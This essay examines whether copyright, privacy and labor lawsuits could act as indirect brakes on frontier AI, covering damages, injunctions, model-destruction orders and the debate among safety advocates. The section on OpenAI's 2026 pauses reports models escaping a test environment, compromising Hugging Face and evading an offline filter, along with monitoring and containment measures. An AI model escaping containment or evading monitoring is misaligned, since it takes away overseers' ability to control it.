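# Copyright, Data Protection and Labor Claims as Indirect Brakes on Frontier AI Development

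## The three kinds of claim and how each could slow AI development

Authors, publishers, privacy regulators, performers and data workers (people who label data, rate model answers or moderate content used in building AI) have brought claims against AI developers over copying, personal information, pay and working conditions. These claims do not concern catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or harm of similar size. Some people who worry about that risk still hope the claims will act as an indirect brake, meaning a legal claim or rule made for another purpose that slows AI development as a side effect. Whether that hope is reasonable depends first on which stage of building a model each claim affects.

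### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists three inputs that drive progress at the frontier: computing power, data and algorithms. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. All of this depends on human labor, from the researchers who design the algorithms to the data workers who clean and label the data. Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power, more data and larger models.

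Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model guesses each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the correct token is slightly more likely next time. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which training raises the likelihood of "people" after "there are few". Pretraining can use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. It also uses most of the books, articles and web pages that people sue over.

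In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to how well it did. The score can come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. This stage requires tasks and ways of marking them, which developers can commission instead of scraping from the web.

Developers have been putting more effort into this later stage. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, cites a statement by Scale AI, which supplies training data, that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts the best share of computing power for reinforcement learning at about 20% for the smallest models tested and about 28% for the largest, though even the largest was tiny by frontier standards. According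 to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, the pace of progress on the group's capability index nearly doubled in April 2024, which roughly coincides with the growing focus on reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that this focus caused the speedup.

The shift matters for every claim about data. A ruling on novels would heavily affect pretraining but hardly affect training on math problems with checkable answers. But reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so a developer without a good one has little to improve, while a developer that already has one can keep improving it even without access to new text.

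### What each body of law protects

Copyright gives the creators of books, journalism, music, images and software the exclusive right, for a limited time, to copy, adapt and distribute their work. Authors, news publishers, record companies and visual artists bring most of the claims. *Can Copyright Survive AI?* (González Salmerón, 2025) puts the number of American suits at nearly 40 by June 2025, and *The AI copyright question has no easy answers* (Dorrell) later puts it at more than 50. The plaintiffs make much the same complaint, that a company copied the work without permission or payment and used it to build a product that may compete with the people who made it. Developers copy works when they download them, move them between storage systems, convert their format and feed them to the model in batches, and the U.S. Copyright Office considers that each of these steps may infringe. If a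 model can produce a near-identical copy of a work without being given its text, the Office also sees a strong argument that the weights contain a copy.

The developers' main defense in the United States is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* sets out in plain terms:

- The purpose and character of the use. Noncommercial use helps the copier, and so does "transformative" use, which adds something new and does not substitute for the original. AI companies argue that training turns works into statistical patterns and so changes their purpose.
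- The nature of the work. A novel or a song has stronger protection than a technical article.
- The amount taken. Training usually takes whole works, which counts against the developer, although courts have sometimes found the copying of an entire work fair.
- The effect on the market for the work, now and in the future. Judges in AI cases have disagreed about whether a flood of competing machine-written books counts as harm of this kind.

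No single factor decides whether copying is fair, and there is no set percentage or number of words that a developer can safely copy. It therefore learns whether its copying was fair only afterward, often years later.

Other places have written the permission into statute through text and data mining exceptions, which allow people to copy works for computer analysis. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has one exception for research organizations and a general one that covers companies with lawful access to a work, unless the rights holder has reserved its rights. Japan's exception is broader and does not let rights holders reserve their rights, though it excludes copying that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. An opt-out is a rights holder's notice that its content may not be collected for AI training. It often takes the form of a line in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages of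 a website that automated crawlers should not visit. The file does not block crawlers, so its effect depends on whether the crawler's operator complies and what the law requires.

Data protection law covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, including information that is already public. The statute that matters most for AI is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). National regulators enforce it, often after complaints from individuals or campaign groups. Complainants object that developers scrape people's details without their knowledge and that a trained model may repeat those details to strangers. A developer needs a legal ground for using such data, and since it cannot get consent from everyone who appears on the web, it will tend to rely on "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national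 regulators, describes a three-step test for this ground in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest; it must have no less intrusive way of pursuing it; and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. People can also object to the use of their data or, under certain conditions, demand its erasure. Respecting robots.txt, which can also matter under copyright law, is among the measures that can count in a developer's favor.

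Labor law protects pay, hours, safety and the right to organize and bargain. Data workers, many of whom work for contractors in poorer countries, complain of low pay, insecure contracts and, in the case of moderators, long exposure to violent or sexual material. Performers and writers act mostly through their unions and object to companies using their voices, faces and scripts to build or run systems that could replace them. Their complaint is largely about what companies do with a finished model, so it is poorly suited to slowing the training of the next one. Data workers are more directly involved in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes data curation and some later training as labor-intensive and therefore sensitive to wages and to rules on cross-border contracting, but it also notes that artificially generated data is reducing the need for human labor.

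### Four routes from a claim to a slowdown

The claims could most obviously slow AI development by making data unavailable. This could happen if publishers win a ruling, websites opt out, a regulator tells a developer not to use personal data, or raters stop work. The loss slows the frontier only if the missing material contributes to what the best models can do, nothing else can replace it, and it affects the leading developers' future models, since existing models keep what they have learned. The U.S. Copyright Office treats it as an open question how much data a developer needs and how much each addition helps. Token counts may overstate or understate the importance of lost data. Developers prize books because they are edited and factually rich, and in a language model that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google described in 2022, some 4 million books supplied about a fifth of the dataset.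 Older works in the public domain are a poor replacement for tasks that involve modern language. Losing data would matter more if text became scarce, and Pablo Villalobos and colleagues forecast in 2024 that, on current trends, developers would be training on roughly the whole stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. Licensed text, generated text and reinforcement-learning tasks all make such losses matter less.

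Claims also cost money, in damages, settlements, fines, license fees and higher wages. This cost slows frontier development only if the developer has to take the money from chips or researchers and cannot raise more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, with the next generation projected at $1 billion to $10 billion. Dorrell reports that Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, which equals the computing cost of three runs at $500 million each. This comparison overstates the slowing effect, because a training run is only one part of a developer's budget and investors may cover the bill. The effect also depends on whether the payment recurs. A settlement for past copying does not change the cost of the next model, whereas a license fee or a wage rise adds to the cost of every later model.

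A court or regulator may instead stop a model or a training run. The extreme case is a model destruction order, which requires a developer to delete a trained model because of how the developer obtained the training data. Such an order slows frontier development if it covers the newest model, or one still in training, and the developer cannot quickly replace it. An order against a two-year-old model would do little, because the developer was about to retire it. The EDPB mentions retraining as a remedy that regulators may consider when they decide whether erasure would be proportionate. A developer with lawfully obtained data and available chips would need weeks or months to retrain, so the order would delay it by roughly that long. Orders also have limited reach. A company banned from offering a chatbot in one country loses customers there but can continue training, and no court can recall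 weights that a developer has already published. Users downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than 6 million times in one month, according to Hugging Face figures cited by the U.S. Copyright Office.

Legal uncertainty can delay a company's decisions before any claimant has won. A company unsure whether its dataset is lawful might leave out a source, wait for an appeal, or postpone a training run until its lawyers are satisfied. This slows frontier development only if the company fears a legal loss more than falling behind a competitor, and if its hesitation affects training, not just a product launch. González Salmerón describes companies gathering training data on the assumption that training was legal, without waiting for courts to confirm it, which suggests that the fear of falling behind is strong. The EDPB's list of privacy safeguards includes an explicit delay, a reasonable interval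 between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. This need not hold up a model if the developer spends the interval on other work.

### Three possible outcomes

Any of these routes can hurt a company without slowing AI, so the test is when anyone, anywhere, first reaches a given level of capability. If the claim makes that date later than it would have been, it has slowed AI development. If the date stays about the same but a firm or country under fewer legal constraints gets there instead of the original leader, the result is displacement. If the same developer gets there on the same date but pays more, the claim has only raised costs. These effects can combine, since a competitor abroad may take the lead and still get there a few months later than the original leader would have.

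A court's decision alone determines little about how much a claim slows AI development. In a hypothetical case, a developer called Northgate plans to release a stronger model in June but loses a copyright suit. The court awards publishers $2 billion and bars Northgate from training further models on two million of their books without a license.

Suppose that the publishers refuse to sell, nothing else works as well as the books, and Northgate's competitors are under the same prohibition. Northgate releases its model the following March, and nobody has matched it in the meantime, so frontier development has slowed by nine months. Now suppose that one competitor trains on the same books in a country whose text and data mining exception allows it, and releases an equally capable model in June. Northgate is still nine months late, but frontier development is not delayed. Or suppose that the publishers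 agree to a license for $300 million a year and investors cover both bills. Northgate then has less money but still releases its model in June, as planned.

Only the first version involves a delay, and those nine months would not necessarily make a catastrophe less likely. They might if researchers used the time to find better ways of controlling models or governments used it to write rules, but the time might also go unused. A model trained on fewer novels could write worse prose and still be just as good at breaking into computer systems.

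## The argument over using these claims to reduce catastrophic risk

People worried about catastrophic risk have argued since 2022 over whether to help creators and workers bring these claims. An early proposal on an online forum concerned DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Artists felt that OpenAI had violated their rights by training on their pictures, but American lawsuits are expensive. The poster suggested that donors pay for a suit, as the investor Peter Thiel had done against the news site Gawker. A well-funded case would be more likely to set a precedent that developers must license their data. Licensing would shrink the supply of data, which would weaken models and leave more time for safety research.

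Most of the replies were doubtful. Some people expected courts to treat training as fair use. Others thought a licensing rule would favor giant companies that could pay and countries with little respect for the law. The digital rights group EFF still makes a similar argument about giant companies, saying the copyright rulings will help determine whether an open market or an oligopoly shapes AI. One person worried that a shortage of text might push developers away from models that predict text and toward agents built by reinforcement learning, which need less copyrighted material and which that person considered more dangerous. Developers have since combined the two methods without any licensing rule.

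### Ellen's plan to fund lawsuits

In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the research program AI Safety Camp, posted a funding proposal on Manifund titled *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*. He asked donors for $40,000 to cover six months of his own pay. Further money could go to preparing a class action by data workers against OpenAI or a European copyright case, at $45,000 each. Ellen wanted to begin with claims about data and move on to claims about unsafe products and pollution from computing.

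Ellen wrote that companies were scaling quickly, while most people who had studied the control of advanced AI for a decade or more expected a solution to take many decades at the current pace of research. If lawsuits slowed the companies, he argued, researchers could catch up or find out that control is impossible. The argument needs only a less pessimistic premise, that safety research is behind and that more time would help.

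Ellen preferred lawsuits to new rules partly because the laws already exist. He also thought companies could weaken rules about risk more easily than they could escape a suit. Lobbyists help shape rules, and a developer may end up judging the dangers of its own models, whereas in his view a company in court can only try not to lose. But a company facing a suit can also settle, as Anthropic did with authors, or lobby for a new copyright exception. One commenter objected that almost nothing restricted scaling at the time, so new rules could hardly make matters worse. Ellen answered that the right comparison was with the stricter rules governments might otherwise adopt.

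The plan was also meant to build alliances. Artists, writers and data workers were already organizing but had little money. Researchers who studied the present harms of AI resented how much funding went to work on extinction risk. Ellen hoped that funding without conditions would ease the hostility.

He cited a prediction market, where people bet on future events, that gave a 24% chance that copyright law would make generative AI trained on art collected from the web illegal in the United States in 2027. That forecast covers only the legality of training on art. Even if such a ruling would delay the frontier by nine months, as in the Northgate example, a 24% chance of it amounts to an average delay of about two months. Donors could claim credit only for the part of that delay their money had added.

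A commenter defended the plan with an analogy. An environmental group wants to stop a coal plant because of its emissions, while the plant's neighbors are suing because it lacks proper planning permission and will spoil their view. Moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy the neighbors but not the environmentalists. The commenter still thought the environmentalists would be foolish not to help with the suit, since it delays the developer and costs it money, new sites are hard to find, and the developer may give up.

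The analogy depends heavily on the shortage of sites. A coal plant cannot run without a site, but a developer that loses one set of books may well find a substitute. Climate campaigners also share the goal of less warming. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little such agreement among people worried about AI, whose concerns range from copyright and jobs to extinction.

### Objections and replies

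One commenter pointed out that fair royalties might satisfy most creators and leave the models just as dangerous. The commenter welcomed the lawsuits but wanted new money to go toward an indefinite global pause. Ellen replied that competing companies would never pay enough, and that creators wanted developers to ask for consent, not just pay them. Creators' groups have since asked for both. According to TechYes' *Human artistry campaign ai licensing artists*, a coalition that includes the Recording Industry Association of America and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA is calling for licensing agreements and a right to opt out. But the coalition also complains that unlicensed copying threatens "America's AI superiority", which conflicts with the goal of slowing frontier development.

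Other alliances do aim to slow AI development. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes a protest in London in February 2026, where the head of the campaign group PauseAI Global told a crowd with concerns ranging from art and labor to safety that they had all reached the same conclusion, that AI should slow down. The following month, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) listed SAG-AFTRA among the organizations supporting a joint set of principles with safety advocates. The principles, set out in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They also call for people to be able to delete their personal data from training sets. None of them covers copyright, which the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union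 federation, added in its own statement. The coalition therefore asks directly for limits on dangerous AI rather than relying on copyright to produce them.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would drift toward causes with wider appeal, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies, and would keep pressing demands that the technology had made obsolete. He prefers small groups that each speak for a particular constituency, and suggests artists and copyright as one possible focus. He values such groups for the political support they can bring, whether or not a copyright rule slows any training run. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First is more hopeful about a broad movement, and says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that people who feel today's harms most strongly may still believe in the catastrophic ones.

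Courts may also be too slow. A commenter offered to contribute if any case was likely to finish within six to twelve months. Ellen replied that many suits could run in parallel and that a global agreement would take longer, since the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took from 1946 to 1968. A suit may well be faster than a treaty, but it also has to outpace AI development. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and no resolution in sight, even in the trial court.

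Wilf-Townsend argues that delay also affects who wins. As companies and investors put more money into AI, judges become more reluctant to rule that ordinary training is illegal, because such a ruling could badly damage a large industry. On this account, the longer a suit takes, the less likely it is to win the one remedy that would seriously slow AI development. Ellen was counting on injunctions, which courts can grant much faster. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a federal judge who quickly blocked the Defense Department from labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But that order protected a developer's business, while a creator who wants to halt training is asking a court to restrict one.

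Ellen largely accepted the objection that a lost case can do harm. A commenter had argued that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, weakened American antitrust policy by losing cases against technology companies. In his request to donors, Ellen warned that a badly prepared suit could set a bad precedent or prevent the same group of people from suing the company again. He wanted to prepare a European case rigorously instead of filing fast, because judges there consider earlier decisions even though these do not bind them. A loss would also remove some of the legal uncertainty that might make developers hesitate.

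Some safety advocates feared that lawsuits would damage their relationships inside the companies. One wrote that nuisance lawsuits would turn sympathetic employees against safety advocates and probably achieve little. Another critic, commenting on the Manifund request, could not see how suing people would cause less conflict than cooperating with them. Ellen thought conflict with the developers was unavoidable. In his view, years of cooperation had given the developers money, staff and credibility while they kept scaling, and had taken away much of safety advocates' leverage. The first critic conceded that working only from the inside had failed, and wanted to combine it with public pressure.

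More recent evidence on this point is mildly encouraging for Ellen. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees of the leading developers, including senior executives, asked the U.S. government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. They asked after more than three years of copyright suits. But creators brought most of those suits for their own reasons, and employees might react differently if they learned that safety groups had paid for the suits.

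Copyright suits may also speed AI up. When another forum user asked whether they were delaying advanced AI, the only person who answered said they were probably accelerating it very slightly, by giving developers another reason to work on artificial data. The person who answered compared AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which learned partly from human games, with its successor AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and became stronger. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate endless games and score them perfectly, but most writing can't be scored this way. Ellen doubted that a model could handle the full range of conversation without training on the kinds of text people use in conversation, though he accepted that licensed textbooks might be enough for a fairly good chatbot. Developers also have other strong reasons to make artificial data, so lawsuits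 can explain only part of that work.

### Whether the claims hit dangerous models

Even if the suits succeed, they restrict training according to whose data or labor a developer used, and a model's danger depends on other things. An illustrator may have a strong claim against the maker of an image generator that poses almost no catastrophic risk. If a developer trains a model to break into computers using exercises written by its own well-paid staff, there may be nobody outside the company with a claim.

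Matthew Barnett was the first to state this objection in full, in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022), a post about the campaign against AI art. Barnett agreed that delay could be good in principle, but argued that if the law blocks only data, developers will continue to improve their algorithms and buy computing power. When the restriction ends, they can combine these with the newly available data and make a sudden leap, which people in the field call an overhang. Barnett considered this more dangerous than steady progress. He also feared that a poorly designed rule would be hard to replace with a better one.

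His most specific worry was about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. If copyright law left developers with only public-domain text, talking to a model might be like talking to someone from 95 years ago, and researchers might lose data they need to make models safe. One commenter added that models pick up human values largely by imitating human writing, so a rule that excludes many writers would leave out their values too.

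Other commenters found this unconvincing. They thought alignment research mostly needs ratings and direct feedback, which copyright barely affects, and that a strong restriction on data would clearly slow capabilities while its effect on alignment was speculative. One proposed a better test, which compares how much harder a rule makes safety research with how much harder it makes dangerous research. These replies weaken Barnett's point about alignment data, but they do not show that copyright would restrict the most dangerous models more than others.

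Barnett allowed an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away. Supporting badly designed rules would then be "desperate, but sensible", because there might be no other chance. Five years from his post is December 2027. Short timelines make an untargeted lawsuit easier to justify but less likely to finish in time.

### When an untargeted delay helps

Another commenter on Barnett's post tried to work out when a limit on data or computing power reduces the danger by comparing the resources needed for three kinds of world-changing AI. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer with ideal algorithms could build an unsafe system using 40 units of resources and a safe one using 60. Today's brute-force methods need 100 units and produce an unsafe system.

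A limit of 80 would then be good, because it prevents the crude system but leaves room for the safe one. A limit of 30 prevents all three and gains time. A limit of 50 is the worst, since developers can build the unsafe system but lack the resources for the safe one. Governments that began at 30 and gradually raised the limit would pass through 50. The commenter guessed that the three systems come in this order, but was unsure about that and about the whole question. A copyright ruling could set the limit anywhere on this scale, since no judge would be choosing the level with safety in mind.

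Delaying a catastrophe by a year gives everyone another year of life, even if nobody uses the time to reduce the risk. The delay makes a catastrophe less likely only if something that reduces the risk advances while dangerous capabilities are held back. The researcher Nate Soares has argued that some alignment work has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people cannot replace time. If he is right, any delay helps this kind of work, whatever caused it. A delay could also help a government finish writing safety rules, provided the delay holds back every leading developer and lasts until the rules take effect.

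Slowing development helps less with safety work that needs the newest models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Delaying those models would delay the defenses too. A lawsuit also uses money and staff time that a developer might otherwise have spent on safety, although it might equally have spent them on scaling.

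### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

For comparison with these legal claims, OpenAI twice stopped part of its training in 2026 because of danger. In July its models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early August the company concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the critical level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold after that.

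Staff used the time to strengthen the barriers around risky experiments, test their own defenses by attacking them, and extend automatic monitoring. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when moving work to the more secure systems.

The second pause followed a September 20 incident described in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A research model found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it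 had checked its repairs and tested them against attack. It decided to replace the model involved with one from a new training run.

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general rule requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had built offline training environments and used its strongest models to look for ways out of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for each stage from research to public release, including isolated environments for models in development and close monitoring once staff use the models.

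A copyright injunction in the same months would probably have stopped different work. Creators' claims mainly concern the text used in pretraining, while the incidents occurred mostly in reinforcement learning and testing and involved models that could run code or reach other systems. The injunction would also have ended on different terms, because a publisher that accepted a license fee in September would have let training continue with the gap in the filter still open.

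The pauses are only weak evidence that a targeted delay prevents catastrophe. The September escape came about a month after OpenAI announced its August improvements, so the first pause had not fixed the problem. Some of the new monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real goals. Not all frontier developers paused, either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days before the August announcement that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

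Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote on X that slowing down should mean developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Andrew Freedman, head of the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of a slowdown would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. Lawsuits have an advantage here because a court can hold a developer back despite market pressure. But a judge deciding a copyright claim has little reason to ask whether the model is safe before letting training resume.

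## What courts and regulators can order

Most remedies for breaking copyright, privacy or labor law make a developer pay for what it has already done. Only a few can stop the developer: an injunction against further copying, an order to delete a model, or a ban on using people's data. A publisher that wins an injunction can still let the developer continue by selling it a license. A privacy regulator can't sell a license, so its ban normally lasts until the developer complies or wins an appeal.

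### Damages for copying

An American copyright owner who wins a suit can ask for its losses plus the infringer's profit from the copying. Both are hard to prove when a work was one of millions in a training set. The owner can instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The U.S. Code's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* normally lets a court award $750 to $30,000 per infringed work. The court may go up to $150,000 if the owner proves the infringement was willful, or down to $200 if the infringer proves it had no reason to think it was infringing. An owner gets one award per work in a case, so a company that trained five models on the same novel would pay for that novel once.

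The owner of an American work cannot sue until the U.S. Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. The owner also cannot get statutory damages for copying that began before registration, unless the work was registered within three months of publication. Book publishers and large newspapers register routinely, but hardly anyone registers a blog post or a forum comment. Someone who registers late can still claim actual losses, but for a single blog post these would be tiny compared with the cost of a suit, so much of the copyrighted text on the web has no remedy worth pursuing.

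Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the news publishers suing OpenAI claim infringement of 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. At the statutory minimum of $750 each, damages would total $8.1 billion. They would total $324 billion at $30,000 each, the most a court can award without willfulness, and $1.62 trillion at $150,000 each, the maximum for willful infringement. In the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026), lawyers for authors who are also suing describe OpenAI as a $1 trillion business. The $8.1 billion minimum would cover the computing for 16 frontier training runs at $500 million each.

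The minimum and maximum both assume that the publishers win, though the judge has yet to decide whether the training was fair use, and that all 10.8 million works qualify and count separately. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation, such as a newspaper issue, as one work. If the average issue contained 150 articles and the court counted issues, the 10.8 million works would become 72,000, and the range would fall to between $54 million and $10.8 billion. Courts in New York look at whether the owner issued the pieces together or separately, so the publishers could reply that they put each article online on its own page.

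The maximum also requires willful infringement of every work. A developer can answer that it honestly believed training was fair use. Two California judges accepted the fair use defense for training in 2025, which makes such a belief easier to defend (Dunning and Bepko, *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, 2026). The Supreme Court also held in 1919 that the Constitution bars a statutory award that is severe and wholly out of proportion to the offense.

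Anthropic's dispute with authors shows that a company may pay far less than the maximum damages. Law professor Ed Lee estimated that Anthropic could owe up to $1.05 trillion (Nolan, 2025, *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in ‘business-ending’ damages*). The company settled for $1.5 billion, about one seven-hundredth of that. The settlement still came to roughly $3,000 a book, four times the statutory minimum.

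According to a note printed with the U.S. Code, a court must award at least the minimum statutory damages for each separate work. If a judge found that OpenAI had infringed all 10.8 million works but thought $8.1 billion excessive, the judge could not choose a lower figure per article. To reduce the award, the judge would have to count fewer works, find that OpenAI had infringed innocently, or rely on the constitutional limit. An award of that size could affect a developer before it became final, since a losing defendant usually has to post a bond or other security to delay payment during an appeal.

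### Orders to stop copying

An American court may grant a temporary or final injunction on terms it considers reasonable, but a copyright owner who wins is not automatically entitled to one. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the Supreme Court set four conditions. The owner must show that it has suffered harm that cannot be undone, that money cannot adequately compensate for that harm, that it would suffer more without an injunction than the defendant would with one, and that the injunction would not harm the public interest.

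Many publishers sell training licenses, and a developer can cite those deals as proof that money would be an adequate remedy. Authors have a better argument that money is not enough if they refuse to license on any terms, or if they are losing readers to AI and nobody can measure how many. On hardship and the public interest, a developer would point to the customers who depend on its models.

The Supreme Court had already shown some reluctance to require injunctions in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001). Freelance writers won a ruling that the New York Times, now a plaintiff against OpenAI, and other publishers had infringed their copyrights by putting their articles into electronic databases. The Court said that an injunction need not follow and that the two sides could agree on payment instead.

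A temporary injunction could in principle interrupt training before a trial. The plaintiffs would have to show that they were likely to win, which is hard while the law on fair use is unsettled. The injunction would also tend to cover only the plaintiffs' works, as in the Northgate example, and leave the developer free to train on everything else.

Courts may be unable to stop copyright infringement in work for the American government. According to a note in the U.S. Code, a court cannot grant an injunction against infringement for which the federal government is liable, which can include copying by a contractor with the government's authorization. The copyright owner's remedy is then to sue the government for money. A developer that trained a military model on those terms could therefore continue even if the copying was unlawful.

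### Whether a model's weights contain copies

Destroying a model would hurt a developer more than a ban on future copying would, because the developer would lose something it had already built. Section 503 of the copyright statute allows a court, at the end of a case, to order the destruction of infringing copies and of the molds, masters and other articles that can reproduce them. The court can also impound these items during the case, under the U.S. Code's *Remedies for infringement* (2024).

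Destruction under section 503 matters most if it covers the model's weights as well as the dataset. American copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine's help. If someone can recover a novel from the weights, the novelist can argue that the weights are a copy of the novel, or at least an article for reproducing it. If the model kept only general patterns of language, neither description fits, and the court has little basis under section 503 for ordering its destruction.

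OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, and Google took a similar position. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Before further training, the models reproduced very little, and GPT-4o's longest exact passage was 26 words. Afterward, they reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words. The researchers had not given the models the text of those books, so the passages most likely came from pretraining. The three models also retained largely the same parts of the same books, which suggests that their developers used overlapping data.

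These are the highest results, and the test books included prizewinners and bestsellers, which probably appear in training data more often than obscure books do. Exact copying also seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. That count helps OpenAI argue that its chatbot does not replace the originals, but it is weaker evidence that the weights contain no copies, because a model can store text that it never reproduces for users.

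Liu and colleagues conclude that frontier models store compressed copies of books. American courts have said little about this so far. The judge who ruled for Meta in 2025 considered memorization only as a risk that the model would output protected text, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

A German court went further in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT could repeat in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model and that this was itself a reproduction, regardless of exactly how the memorization worked. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the judges applied Germany's text and data mining exception to the preparation of the dataset but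 not to the memorized lyrics.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in the model and in its answers, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI also had to pay compensation and disclose its revenue from the lyrics. The court did not order OpenAI to delete a model. But filtering the answers would leave the lyrics in the weights, so to comply fully, OpenAI would probably have to retrain the model, edit the weights or withdraw the model from Germany. OpenAI has appealed, and it plans to contest the finding about memorization, according to *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'* (Preiss and Hersey, 2025).

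In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that GEMA's staff needed 176 identical prompts to get a recognizable version of one song. The judges still found that the model contained the song. They ordered Suno to stop copying six songs for training in the United States, storing them in the model and offering that model in Germany. They applied American law to the American training, including the four-part *eBay* test, and rejected Suno's fair use defense. Suno can still appeal, but GEMA can enforce each part of the injunction in the meantime by posting €150,000 as security. The judges also noted that not all models memorize their training data.

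The High Court in London took a different view in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided a week before GEMA's first victory. Getty, a photo agency, had sued over Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion. It dropped its main claim during the trial because the evidence did not show that the training took place in Britain. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) explains that the court therefore never decided whether training infringes copyright. Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by offering the weights for download in Britain. The European Audiovisual Observatory reproduces her finding that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training.

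The two courts considered different evidence and laws. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT could repeat particular lyrics. Getty relied on a British rule that an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, and argued that the article need not contain the photographs. A British court might still find that a model is an infringing copy if the claimant proved that the model had stored a particular work.

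Higher courts may settle some of this. Smith allowed Getty to appeal because the point was new and important. The Court of Appeal hearing, announced in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, took place in November 2026. The EU's highest court is also considering a case from Hungary about Google's chatbot. An adviser to that court has suggested that Google could be liable when the chatbot's answers infringe, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

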